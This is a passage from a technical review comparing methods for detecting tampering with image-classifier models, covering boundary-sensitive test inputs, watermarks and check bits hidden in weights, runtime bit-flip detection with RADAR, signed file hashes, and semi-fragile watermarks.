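This scheme needs many test inputs, and Wang and colleagues make them with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that Kuttichira and colleagues used to shorten their search. They add random noise to the compressed form of a real picture, use the autoencoder to turn the result back into a picture, and keep the pictures that surround the classifier's decision boundary and look natural. The method uses only the classifier's predictions, so it also works for models that have no gradients. Wang and colleagues report that making a test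 input takes about one second, compared with 300 seconds for earlier methods that perturb pixels. According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking*, the weakness of the method is that it is hard to control how close the autoencoder's pictures are to the boundary.

Wang and colleagues report 100% detection with fewer than ten queries, and say about seven are needed. This is a detection rate, so it can't be compared directly with the flip rates above. If seven independent inputs each lie on a tie between two classes, the idealised detection rate is 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99.2%. Ordinary two-way ties should therefore produce roughly the reported result, provided that the modification is large compared with the remaining gap.

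### Points where many classes meet

A search for a two-way tie leaves some sensitivity unused, since a ten-way tie should flip 90% of the time. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, let the owner choose the number of classes, K. Their method, IBSF, takes an ordinary picture and selects the K classes to which the model gives the highest probabilities. It then changes the pixels to maximise the partial entropy,

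H = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where the sum covers only the K selected classes and yᵢ is the probability of class i. For K of three or more, H is largest when the selected classes share all the probability equally. (For K = 2 the maximum is at 0.37 each, with the remaining 0.26 spread over other classes, but the top two still tie.) A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking like the original.

Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity increases with K. They define sensitivity as the expected cross-entropy between the model's probabilities before and after a modification, and assume that the average change in each probability is zero. Sensitivity then reduces to the entropy of the original probabilities, which is log K for a K-way tie. This value doesn't depend on the size of the modification and is the same for an unmodified model, so the proof shows only that many-way ties have high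 entropy. The argument for 1 − 1/K is a better reason to expect these ties to flip more often.

The measured results also fit 1 − 1/K better than log K. From K = 2 to K = 10, log K grows by a factor of 3.3 and 1 − 1/K by a factor of 1.8. In the CIFAR-10 test that Bai and colleagues describe in most detail, the detection rate with one input rose from 35.7% to 65.2%, also a factor of 1.8. Both rates are about 72% of the idealised 1 − 1/K, as expected if the modification often shifted the logits too little to change the predicted label.

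That test used a targeted attack, which fine-tunes only the output layer so that the model mislabels one chosen picture. The other modifications were two kinds of backdoor, fine-tuning on one mislabelled picture, flipping the most damaging bit, and pruning 20% of the model and then fine-tuning it to restore accuracy. Bai and colleagues made ten modified models of each kind and ran 100 checks on each model, using one or five inputs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Using ten models improves on the earlier experiments of He, Zhang and Lee, which apparently reused one modified model per attack for all repeats.

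With K = 2 and one input, sensitive-sample fingerprinting detected one of the backdoors more often than IBSF, by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on traffic signs. That backdoor heavily changes the output layer, and the older method optimises its inputs for that layer. With large K, IBSF detected all the modifications more often, and with five inputs it detected every modified model.

The comparison with PublicCheck qualifies the claim of 100% detection. Bai and colleagues report an improvement of 1.32 times over PublicCheck on the targeted attack, which implies that one PublicCheck input caught about 28% of the modified CIFAR-10 models. At that rate, seven independent inputs would catch 90%. They also found PublicCheck's pictures easier to spot, with visible distortions such as a misshapen eye on a wolf.

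The IBSF experiments also included an attacker who knows the method. The attacker generated 1,000 test inputs and trained the modified model to give the original model's answers on all of them. The modified model eventually passed any check that used the attacker's inputs, but detection with the owner's inputs fell by only about 10%. IBSF starts from many different images, so the owner's inputs probably lie on parts of the boundary that the attacker's don't cover.

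### Both sides of a steep boundary

An input on which two classes tie changes label only half the time, because a modification can move the boundary towards the input or away from it. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* therefore uses a pair of test inputs, one on each side of the boundary. Its search crosses the boundary in very small steps and records the last picture before the crossing and the first one after it. Suppose the two pictures have score gaps of m in opposite directions, and a modification shifts both gaps by the same amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the shift is larger than m in either direction, exactly one label flips. The pair therefore detects the modification with probability 2Φ(−m/s), which approaches 100% as m shrinks. Two unrelated inputs on two-way ties would reach only 75%.

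The method is also designed to increase s. Gao and colleagues argue that large logits usually mean large outputs in the earlier layers, which make the logits change faster when the weights change. Their loss function therefore favors logits that are both large and nearly equal. AID has the same goal but works neuron by neuron, which takes longer. For 150 inputs to a ResNet-152, 1,000 steps took 430 seconds with AID and 185 seconds with the new method.

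Making 102 classes tie is difficult, so the method adds an extra layer that converts the model's N logits into two. The owner derives the layer's weights from a secret key, and each user can have a different key. As the paper describes it, the checker adds the same layer during detection, which would require the API to return all the logits. Yet the paper defines a detection as a change in the network's top label, so it isn't clear whether the method works with label-only access.

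Gao and colleagues tested 150 pairs of inputs on three models. For a fair comparison, they also randomly paired the inputs from AID and the iterative search, and counted a pair as successful if the label of either input changed. They made this comparison after inserting a backdoor.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary pictures | Iterative search, one input / pair | AID, one input / pair | Sample pairs |
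|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.86% | 62.46% / 86.13% | 61.59% / 85.40% | 99.59% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.00% | 46.47% / 73.66% | 47.80% / 74.93% | 92.61% |
| Flowers102, ResNet-152 | 3.20% | 27.47% / 47.60% | 29.27% / 48.47% | 99.20% |

The traffic-sign results are close to the idealised 50% for one tied input and 75% for two, and they hardly depend on the size of the modification. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model at learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, the results for the iterative search stayed between 47% and 48% for one input and between 72% and 76% for a pair, as expected for inputs so close to the boundary that even the smallest shift exceeds the gap. The results for the sample pairs rose from 51% at the lowest learning rate to 100% at the highest.

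Quantization to 8 bits was the exception, with the sample pairs doing worse than random pairs from either rival method on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, they detected the quantized model 44.67% of the time, compared with 54.67% for the iterative search and 64.00% for AID. One member of each pair alone reached 41.33%, so the second added almost nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that random pairs gain from being independent. But their own pairs should gain even more, because a shift in either direction should flip one member. The result suggests that quantization doesn't move the boundary in the simple way the pairs were designed to detect.

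It is also hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning results. On CIFAR-10, the sample pairs reportedly detected fine-tuning 77.56% of the time at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹ and 49.71% of the time at 10⁻¹⁰. Quantizing to 8 bits changes the weights far more than such fine-tuning can. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so most steps at a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would round to no change. One possible explanation is batch normalization, a component of ResNets that rescales each layer's outputs using running averages of the data. These averages normally update during training whatever the learning rate is. If Gao and colleagues didn't freeze them, the check may have detected the new averages, not the fine-tuned weights. Training with a learning rate of zero would test this.

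*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines steepness with IBSF's many-way ties. It searches the decision boundary for points where the outputs respond strongly to changes in the weights. Maximising that response directly would be slow, because the response is itself a gradient and the search would need its gradient. SDBF uses the size of the logits as a substitute, as Gao and colleagues do. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the search can make the logits larger without breaking the tie. SDBF also uses a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy to spread the test inputs over different parts of the boundary, much as MANC spreads them over different neurons.

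In the idealised calculation, the flip probability at an exact tie is 1 − 1/K for any steepness s. Greater steepness helps when the search stops short of the boundary or the modification is very small. It should also let the owner keep test inputs at a safer distance from the boundary without losing sensitivity.

A method that depends on steep decision boundaries, such as SDBF, might fail on a model with smooth ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist images with tiny changes meant to cause errors, smooths the boundary, so SDBF's evaluation includes two large CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way. Detection of light fine-tuning fell slightly for test inputs on the boundary between two classes but stayed high for inputs where more classes meet. A plausible reason is that adversarial training mainly smooths the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class.

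### Test inputs optimised on modified models

In MiSentry (2024), the owner makes a collection of modified copies of the model, then optimises test inputs so that the copies classify them differently from the original. The method doesn't rely on a theory of where the boundary is steep or how it moves. It is apparently the one that He, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*. Their published code builds on an existing toolkit for attacking robust watermarks, which is a convenient source of modifications.

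Inputs optimised on modified copies of the model can exploit patterns that real modifications have. If fine-tuning tends to favour certain classes, for example, inputs optimised on fine-tuned copies can use that tendency, whereas the methods above treat every direction alike. However, the inputs may become specialised to the kinds of modification in the collection, so a test of such a method has to include other kinds, not just new copies made in the same way.

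### Which results can be compared

The table gives the settings of the four papers described in most detail above.

| | Generator (2022) | Iterative search (2023) | Sample pairs (2024) | IBSF (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and data | ResNet-18 to -152 on CIFAR-10; ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 on MNIST; ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; VGG-19 on TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10; VGG-16 on traffic signs; ResNet-152 on Flowers102 | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10; 7-layer network on traffic signs; DenseNet-121 on ImageNet |
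| Test inputs | 100 | 100 | 150 pairs | 1 or 5, from a pool of 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ for ResNet-18, 10⁻⁵ for larger models | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³ | not given |
| Epochs | 60 | 100 | not given | not given |
| Pruning | none | none | 0.1% and above | 20%, then fine-tuning |
| Quantization | none | none | 8-bit | none |
| Measure | share of labels unchanged, averaged over epochs | flip rate, averaged over epochs | share of pairs with at least one flip | detection rate over 10 models per attack |
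| Baselines | generators with parts of the loss removed | ordinary pictures, random noise, the generator | ordinary pictures, AID, iterative search | sensitive-sample fingerprinting, PublicCheck |
| A CIFAR-10 result | 74% flip at 10⁻³ | 80% flip at 10⁻³ | 100% of pairs at 10⁻⁵ | 65.2% with one input, targeted attack |

The four figures in the last row are not directly comparable because they describe different modifications and three of them use different measures. The figure for sample pairs is based on two queries at a time, and the others on one. IBSF has the lowest figure, but it comes from an attack that its makers chose because it changes the model so little.

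Even the first two figures, which seem the most comparable because both are flip rates at the same learning rate, come from different models. The 2022 paper also changed only part of the network and included backdoor pictures in its training data. Results for methods that appear in two papers show how much such details can matter. All the tests below used CIFAR-10 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Source of the result | Model | Test inputs that flip | Ordinary pictures that flip |
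|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | its own paper (2022) | ResNet-50 | 54% to 75%, depending on a | not given |
| Generator | iterative-search paper (2023) | ResNet-50 | 21% | 1.21% |
| Iterative search | its own paper (2023) | ResNet-50 | 75% | 1.21% |
| Iterative search | sample-pairs paper (2024) | ResNet-18 | 31% | 12.68% |

Each method did far worse in its successor's paper than in its own. For the generator, part of the reason may be the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The 2022 paper fine-tuned this model with Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, even when the gradient is small. The 2023 paper used stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies the learning rate by the gradient and often makes much smaller changes. The same learning rate can therefore produce very different modifications. The 2023 paper also doesn't report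 which value of a it used for the generator, and changing a alone moved the original result from 54% to 75%.

The drop for the iterative search is more likely due to its step size than to a larger modification in the original paper. The fine-tuning in the 2024 paper was probably the larger modification, since it changed the labels of about ten times as many ordinary pictures, yet it flipped fewer than half as many test inputs. The 2023 paper moved each CIFAR-10 pixel by 10⁻⁵ at a time. Gao and colleagues ran the method with steps of 10⁻³, which are 100 times as large if both papers scale pixels the same way, and such steps can overshoot a narrow tie. They used steps of 10⁻⁶ for the final approach of their own method on the ResNets. Much of the advantage they report at low learning rates may come from this finer search rather than from pairing or large logits.

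Some of the paired baseline figures also reflect either an error or an undisclosed difference in procedure. At a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰ on CIFAR-10, one AID input reportedly detects fine-tuning 18.21% of the time, and a pair detects it 48.36% of the time. The chance that at least one of two inputs flips can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, which is 36.42% if both come from the same pool.

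Comparisons within one paper are safer because the methods are tested on the same modified models, but they still depend on how carefully the experimenters ran the competing methods. The IBSF experiments are the strongest of the four in this respect. Bai and colleagues ran sensitive-sample fingerprinting from its official code, used both competing methods' default settings unless noted otherwise, and averaged results over ten modified models of each kind. Their results support the claim that inputs tied between more classes are more sensitive, at least for the modifications they tried. They didn't test quantization, and they fine-tuned on harmless data only after pruning.

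## Marks stored in the weights, compared with a cryptographic hash

A verifier who can read the weights can check for changes without relying on a flipped label. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* lists seven methods with a white-box check. In six of them, the owner hides check data in the weights, and the verifier later extracts it and tests whether it still matches the model.

### A hash hidden in the digits

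A SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number computed from the whole model, can serve as check data, but writing it into the weights changes the model's hash. Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, solve this problem with an embedding that the verifier can undo exactly. The verifier extracts the stored hash, restores the original model, hashes it and compares the two hashes.

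The owner first looks for weights that matter little. Guan and colleagues feed pictures through a convolutional layer and use entropy to measure how much each channel's average output varies between pictures. A channel whose output barely varies has low entropy and presumably contributes little, so the owner stores the mark in the lowest-entropy channels.

Next, the owner turns each of these weights into a whole number by taking its second and third significant digits, with the weight's sign, and adding 128. The weight 0.01234 gives 23 and then 151. Suppose 151 is the most common value in the layer. The owner adds one to every value between 151 and the next higher value that no weight has, which leaves 152 empty. Each weight at 151 can now carry one bit. The weight stays at 151 for a 0 and moves to 152 for a 1, which would change 0.01234 to 0.01244. The verifier reads the bits back and subtracts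 one from every value that had moved up. This technique, histogram shifting, comes from image watermarking. Here it changes a weight by at most about 1%.

The verifier also has to know which channels and digits to read. The owner writes this information over the last bits of the layer's weights and stores the original bits at the start of the mark.

Guan and colleagues marked five image classifiers trained on ImageNet and recovered every original model without error. Top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the five most likely, changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. The abstract gives a limit of 0.5, which MobileNet exceeds with marks in three layers. These marks were much longer than a hash requires, with 88,474 bits in each VGG-19 layer, so a real integrity mark should reduce accuracy less. It isn't clear how they fitted so many bits in. One round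 of histogram shifting carries one bit for each weight that has the most common value, so 15% of the weights they selected would need to share that value, but second and third digits usually spread almost evenly over a hundred values.

Guan and colleagues describe their integrity test in one paragraph. They embedded a hash in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 and report that the check detected the tampering wherever they changed or erased weights. They don't say how many changes they tried, but the number hardly matters with SHA-256, because the probability of an accidental match is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

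Forgery is a bigger problem. An attacker who knows Guan and colleagues' method can extract the hash, restore the original model, insert a backdoor and embed a new hash that matches, despite their argument that the method is as secure as SHA-256. They mention encrypting the mark, which would help if only the owner and a trusted verifier held the key. But in their scenario the verifier is a stranger who downloads the model, and a stranger with the key could also forge marks. An owner could avoid this by embedding a digital signature instead of a plain hash, because the owner signs with a private key and anybody can verify with the matching public key. Guan and colleagues didn't test this.

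### NeuNAC and the length of a check value

A single hash shows that something has changed but not where. *NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) proposes a watermark for networks in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. According to the survey, it divides the weights into blocks, computes a short digest of each block's contents, and hides the digest in the coefficients of a Karhunen–Loève transform (KLT). The technique builds on image watermarking work by Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform*, which derives the transform from a secret key image.

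Suppose such an embedding uses a block of two weights, (3, 1), and a secret direction, (0.6, 0.8). The block's coefficient along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. An odd whole part means 1 and an even one means 0, so the block currently stores a 0. To store a 1, the owner moves the block along the secret direction to (3.24, 1.32), where the coefficient is 3.0. If the file format keeps only one decimal, rounding gives (3.2, 1.3), the coefficient falls to 2.96 and the bit is read as 0 again. The owner then has to find nearby one-decimal values that give the right bit, such as (3.3, 1.3), where the coefficient is 3.02. This search is hard with many weights and many bits per block, so Botta and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. An attacker who doesn't know the direction can't tell which changes would preserve the bit.

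The survey criticises NeuNAC for detecting less than 100% of changes even though its verifier can read every weight. Some misses are unavoidable with a short check value. If a block has b check bits and a random change makes each come out right or wrong with equal probability, the change escapes with probability

2⁻ᵇ.

For 8 bits this is 1/256, or about 0.4%. For 32 bits it is about one in 4.3 billion.

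A modification to many blocks goes undetected only if every changed block passes the check. With 8 bits per block, a random change to two blocks goes undetected about once in 65,000 attempts, and fine-tuning, which changes nearly every block, has practically no chance of passing. But if an attacker damages 1,000 blocks, the check will list about four of them as intact, so a 100% detection rate for the whole model doesn't mean that the check locates all the damage.

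### Weights that back each other up

Zhao and colleagues introduced recovery in 2022 with a scheme that replaces the lowest 12 bits of every 32-bit weight with check and backup data and can identify which block contains damage. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) replaces 20 bits and can identify which individual weight is damaged.

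In Gao and colleagues' scheme, the owner shuffles a layer's weights with a secret key and arranges them in a circle, so that each has a predecessor. The first 11 bits of a weight (its sign, its exponent and two bits of its fraction) hold the information to protect. Another group of bits, the mutual check, combines these 11 bits with the predecessor's 11 bits and the key using XOR, which anyone with two of the three inputs can reverse. The last nine bits are a self-check computed from the first 23. If a weight fails its self-check, the verifier can recover its 11 bits from the weight that follows. Gao and colleagues say the mutual check is eight bits long, but it needs eleven for the layout to add up to 32 and for the backup to be complete.

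Recovery fails when both neighbours are damaged. If an attacker replaces a random share r of the weights, about r² of all weights are beyond repair, which is 4% at r = 20% and 81% at r = 90%. This fits the experiment by Gao and colleagues, who replaced random weights in the first layer of four networks and recovered most of the performance as long as they had changed less than 20%. The performance of the smallest network, LeNet, declined steadily up to 90% and then collapsed. Gao and colleagues didn't test damage spread over all the layers.

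Gao and colleagues compute the self-check as a weight's first 23 bits modulo 512. If those bits form an ordinary binary number, the result is just the last nine of them, so the self-check misses any change confined to the other 14. Flipping the weight's sign would pass the self-check, though the mutual checks would still fail. Flipping the twelfth bit would pass both checks every time and change the weight by roughly 6% to 12%. Their tests replaced whole weights at random, which wouldn't reveal either problem. They allow for "other hash function", and a proper one would fix both. Their estimate that one change in 2²⁰ goes undetected assumes two independent checks of 9 and 11 bits, but the formula they print gives about one in 512.

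The owner uses the twelfth bit to repair the model's accuracy. Replacing 20 of 32 bits leaves each weight with very little precision, and in deeper networks the errors build up from layer to layer. The owner sets the twelfth bit of selected weights to whichever value reduces the training loss, and keeps the setting if accuracy improves.

| Network | Original accuracy | 12-bit scheme (Zhao) | 20-bit scheme before repair | After repair |
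|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 97.65% | 97.65% | 97.54% | 97.82% |
| AlexNet | 97.49% | 97.49% | 97.63% | 98.63% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.89% | 71.88% | 64.16% | 72.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.93% | 73.62% | 58.27% | 74.01% |

The repair apparently more than makes up for the loss, even the 15.66 points that ResNet-50 lost. But the algorithm selects settings by their accuracy on the test set, and the final figures seem to come from the same set, so some of the gain may not carry over to new pictures. The ResNets also start with far lower accuracy than AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where they usually do better, so they were probably poorly trained. The abstract's claim to recover "more than 15%" of lost accuracy refers to this repair of damage done by the watermark, not to recovery from an attack.

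### The case for simply signing the file

Checking a mark stored in the weights requires reading them, and anyone who can read the weights can hash them instead. A SHA-256 hash detects any changed bit, does not reduce the model's accuracy, and does not require a search for weights that can be changed harmlessly. Signing the hash also protects it from forgery. This objection to white-box watermarks is hard to answer, and the survey acknowledges that they need a better comparison with cryptographic methods.

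The alternative, signing hashes of the model's files, is also becoming standard practice. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher signs a manifest that lists all the model's files with a hash of each. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog this way. IBM also offers signatures for its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental.

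Hashing takes time because the verifier has to read every byte. *Modelstamp* (2026) measured 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file, or about 310 MiB per second. At that rate, a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 GB) would take about seven minutes. That is acceptable when a server loads a model once, but not before every query. Verifiers can also hash parts of a model in parallel. Sigstore, the project behind the signing software, describes a benchmark that does this with 1 GB shards on a machine with 48 virtual processors. This would reduce the seven minutes to around ten seconds if the disk could read the data fast enough.

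### Location, recovery and a mark inside the file

Gao and colleagues reply that a hash can't locate or repair damage. That is true of one hash over the whole model, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a manifest with a hash for every file and an option to hash files in shards, which locates damage roughly. Smaller blocks locate it more precisely. With one SHA-256 hash for every 4 KiB, or 1,024 weights of 32 bits, the list for a 1 GiB model takes 8 MiB. It shows which blocks have changed, with no realistic chance of missing one, and doesn't alter the weights. Huang and colleagues (2023), whose work the survey describes, embed a tree of hashes in the weights so that Guan and colleagues' method can also locate damage, but the tree would work just as well in a separate file.

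Recovery is a better reason to use a watermark, but only in some settings. A verifier who finds a bad hash can normally download a clean copy, which restores every bit, but a device without a connection may not be able to. Even then, the maker could keep the model at full precision and store the backup bits in a separate file. At 11 bits per weight, that file would be about a third of the model's size. Self-embedding makes sense if the device has no room for the file and the model has enough bits to spare. Many language models don't, because they use the 16-bit format bfloat16, which leaves only four bits after the first twelve.

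A mark embedded in the weights stays with them, whereas a signature file can be left behind when somebody uploads only the weights to another site. The mark also survives a change of file format that keeps every weight exact but alters the file's hash. A hash of the weights themselves would survive that too, and the publisher could put a signature in the file's header. The embedded mark therefore still has an advantage when people strip headers and lose signature files, provided that the recipient knows to expect a mark and has what is needed to check it. Rounding the weights to a lower-precision format would break both the embedded mark and the hash.

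### RADAR and checks during operation

A model can pass its hash check when it loads and change afterwards. In a row-hammer attack, the attacker repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) defends against an attack that uses gradients to choose the most damaging bits to flip. Ten flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.79% to 0.18%.

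Li and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on each of two networks with 8-bit weights and found that it nearly always chose the top bit of a weight. It did so in all 1,000 flips on ResNet-20 and in 913 of 1,000 on ResNet-18. RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

One flip of a top bit moves M by 128 and always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction move it by 256 and change S_A, but two in opposite directions cancel out. To stop an attacker from exploiting this cancellation, a secret key determines which weights are negated in the sum, and each group consists of weights from distant parts of the layer. The processor recalculates the two bits whenever it loads weights and compares them with a copy in its own memory, which the attack is assumed not to reach. If they differ, it sets the whole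 group to zero. This does much less harm than the flipped bit would, because most weights are already close to zero.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | After 10 flips | After recovery, small groups | After recovery, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% (8 weights) | 61.32% (32 weights) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% (128 weights) | 60.69% (512 weights) |

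The abstract gives a recovery in accuracy to above 69% for ResNet-18, but the higher of the two ResNet-18 results here is 66.33%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the 10 flipped bits on ResNet-18. The share of attacks it detects should be higher than the share of flips, since one flagged group is enough to raise an alarm.

With groups of 512 weights on a simulated processor, the check added 0.060 seconds to a ResNet-18 calculation that took 3.268 seconds, and it needed 5.6 KB of secure memory. A conventional error-detecting code, CRC, took 0.317 seconds and 36.4 KB. Li and colleagues didn't time SHA-256. RADAR saves time and memory through specialisation, but this makes it miss most small changes. If somebody adds 1 to a single weight, M crosses a multiple of 128 only about once in 128 cases, so RADAR would miss more than 99% of such changes, while a hash would catch them all. Li and colleagues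 accept this because weaker flips do less damage. On ResNet-20, an attacker limited to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips to do as much harm as 10 flips of the top bit, and a third check bit detects flips of the second-highest bit.

Checking during operation is the strongest reply to the hashing objection. But RADAR stores its check bits outside the weights and doesn't change any weights until it finds an error, so it supports the case for fast checksums more than for embedding.

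### What to measure beyond detection

The published results cover different parts of what an owner would need to know.

| Method | Unit located | Detection reported | Accuracy change from marking | Recovery reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | whole model | every change tried | −0.6 to +0.2 points | none |
| NeuNAC | block | below 100%, according to the survey | some loss, according to Gao and colleagues | none |
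| Gao and colleagues | one weight | 100% | −15.66 to +0.14 points before repair | good below 20% damage, first layer only |
| RADAR | group of weights | 9.6 of 10 flips | none | 60.69% to 66.33%, from 0.18% (ResNet-18) |
| Signed hashes | file or shard | any changed bit | none | needs a clean copy |

MPAI, a standards body, specifies tests for neural network watermarks. For a mark of fixed size, the tests measure its effect on the network's performance, how reliably a detector finds and reads it, and the computation required. These measures are a good start for integrity marks, if the mark is as long as the one the owner would use and accuracy is measured on data that wasn't used to embed it.

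How well a method locates damage has to be evaluated separately, using the share of damaged blocks that the check flags and the share of intact blocks that it flags by mistake, both reported with the block size. For recovery, it is useful to report accuracy before the attack, after the attack and after repair, at several levels of damage and with the damage in different layers.

The choice of modifications matters as much as the choice of measures. Random replacement of whole weights is the easiest change for any check value to detect, and testing with it would have missed the weakness in the self-check described above. Flipping each of a weight's 32 bits in turn takes little time and would have exposed it. A test should also include an attacker who knows the method and tries to write a valid new mark after changing the model. Every table of results should have a row for a signed list of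 block hashes, with its time and storage, because a verifier with access to the weights would otherwise use such a list.

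## Semi-fragile watermarks: which changes count as tampering

A semi-fragile watermark is meant to keep its labels after routine changes, such as a host rounding the weights to save memory, and lose them after harmful ones, such as a host inserting a backdoor. Neither a hash nor the test inputs described above can distinguish these two kinds of change.

### Test inputs with some slack

The best-known method comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Yuan and colleagues make such pictures as test inputs for a black-box check and leave the model itself alone. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* gives their loss as

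L = Loss₁ + a · Loss₂.

The first term fixes the label the model gives to the test input. The second keeps the input's logits close to those of a natural image.

A patent from Chang'an University, *Model fingerprint-based semi-fragile watermark tampering positioning method* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar loss and describes the procedure in more detail. A secret key assigns each starting picture a wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a ship. The owner then picks a real cat picture and adjusts the ship until the model calls it a cat and its logits resemble the real cat's. (The patent says the weight is negative, which would drive the logits apart if the two terms are added, so this is presumably a slip.)

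The weight a affects how far the test input is from the decision boundary. If a is close to zero, only the label matters, and the search can stop just across the boundary, where the input is very fragile. A larger a moves the logits closer to those of a natural picture, whose top class usually leads by a wide margin. The label then stays the same after small changes to the model, but also after some harmful ones.

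The formula for near-ties, flip probability = Φ(−m/s), shows the trade-off. Suppose the shift in the gap between the top two logits has a standard deviation s of 0.5 under routine compression and 3 under a backdoor. The owner tests 20 independent inputs and raises the alarm if any label flips.

| Gap m of the test inputs | Flip rate, compression | Flip rate, backdoor | Alarm after compression | Alarm after backdoor |
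|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small a) | 42% | 49% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 31% | 3% | 99.9% |
| 5 (large a) | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% | 62% |

A semi-fragile watermark should achieve the result in the middle row. But the right gap depends on both values of s, which vary with the model, the kind of compression and the attack, and the owner doesn't know the attack in advance. This is probably why the survey criticises the method for having an a that is hard to set in different situations. If the attacker's change also has an s of 0.5, no value of a will work.

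Zhao and colleagues add another setting, a threshold for the share of test inputs that still get the assigned label. Their verifier reports tampering if the share falls below this threshold. This lets an owner tolerate a few changed labels without making new test inputs.

### What Yuan and colleagues found

Yuan and colleagues treat fine-tuning, pruning and quantization as accidental modifications, and backdoors as malicious. They report detecting malicious tampering with an accuracy of up to 100%, which is a best case, and tolerating accidental modifications with an accuracy above 75%. The second figure could mean that more than 75% of the test inputs kept their labels, in which case a threshold of 75% would accept every accidental modification they tried. It could also mean that the check accepted more than 75% of the accidentally modified models, so that up to one in four caused an alarm.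 They give neither figure with a pruning rate or a bit width, and both matter a great deal, since removing 5% of the weights is a much smaller change than removing 60%.

*Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses test inputs that return their expected labels after normal processing and unstable labels after tampering. It also hides information in the pictures that helps locate the change, with an average accuracy above 99.42%.

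Zhao and colleagues' patent shows one way to do this. The owner divides the weights into groups, compresses and hashes each group, and hides the hashes in the test pictures. The verifier recalculates the hashes from the suspect model and looks for mismatches. This step requires reading the weights, and it lacks the label check's tolerance because quantization changes every group's hash. If a host quantizes a model and an attacker then alters one layer, the method will report damage in every group.

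### Small changes and harmless changes

The loss makes test inputs less sensitive to small changes in the model, but small changes can be harmful. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao and colleagues inserted a backdoor by training the model on ten marked pictures alongside normal ones, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is one of the changes that Yuan and colleagues want to tolerate. Gao and colleagues separately fine-tuned the same models at the same learning rate, so we can roughly compare the share of labels that each change flipped.

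| Inputs | CIFAR-10, backdoor | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | Traffic signs, backdoor | Traffic signs, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.86% | 12.68% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Iterative search | 62.46% | 31.24% | 46.47% | 47.33% |
| AID | 61.59% | 25.38% | 47.80% | 51.02% |

Measured on ordinary pictures, fine-tuning changed the CIFAR-10 model about 15 times as much as the backdoor did, so a check that tolerated changes as large as fine-tuning's would have missed the backdoor. But about twice as many test inputs flipped after the backdoor as after fine-tuning. This is some evidence that a backdoor can move the decision boundary in a recognisable way, which a semi-fragile watermark requires. However, the traffic-sign results show no such difference, and the two kinds of training may have lasted for different lengths of time.

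Quantization presents a similar problem. According to the supplement to *SDBF* (2025), one sensitive sample detected quantized ImageNet models 81.2% of the time and backdoored ones 67.1% of the time. PublicCheck and MiSentry also detected quantization more often than backdoors. An owner who requires more flips before raising the alarm will therefore tend to stop detecting backdoors before quantization. These methods were built to detect any change, so the result doesn't rule out test inputs that respond only to backdoors, but it shows that raising the threshold of an existing method won't make it semi-fragile.

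### Should a check report routine compression?

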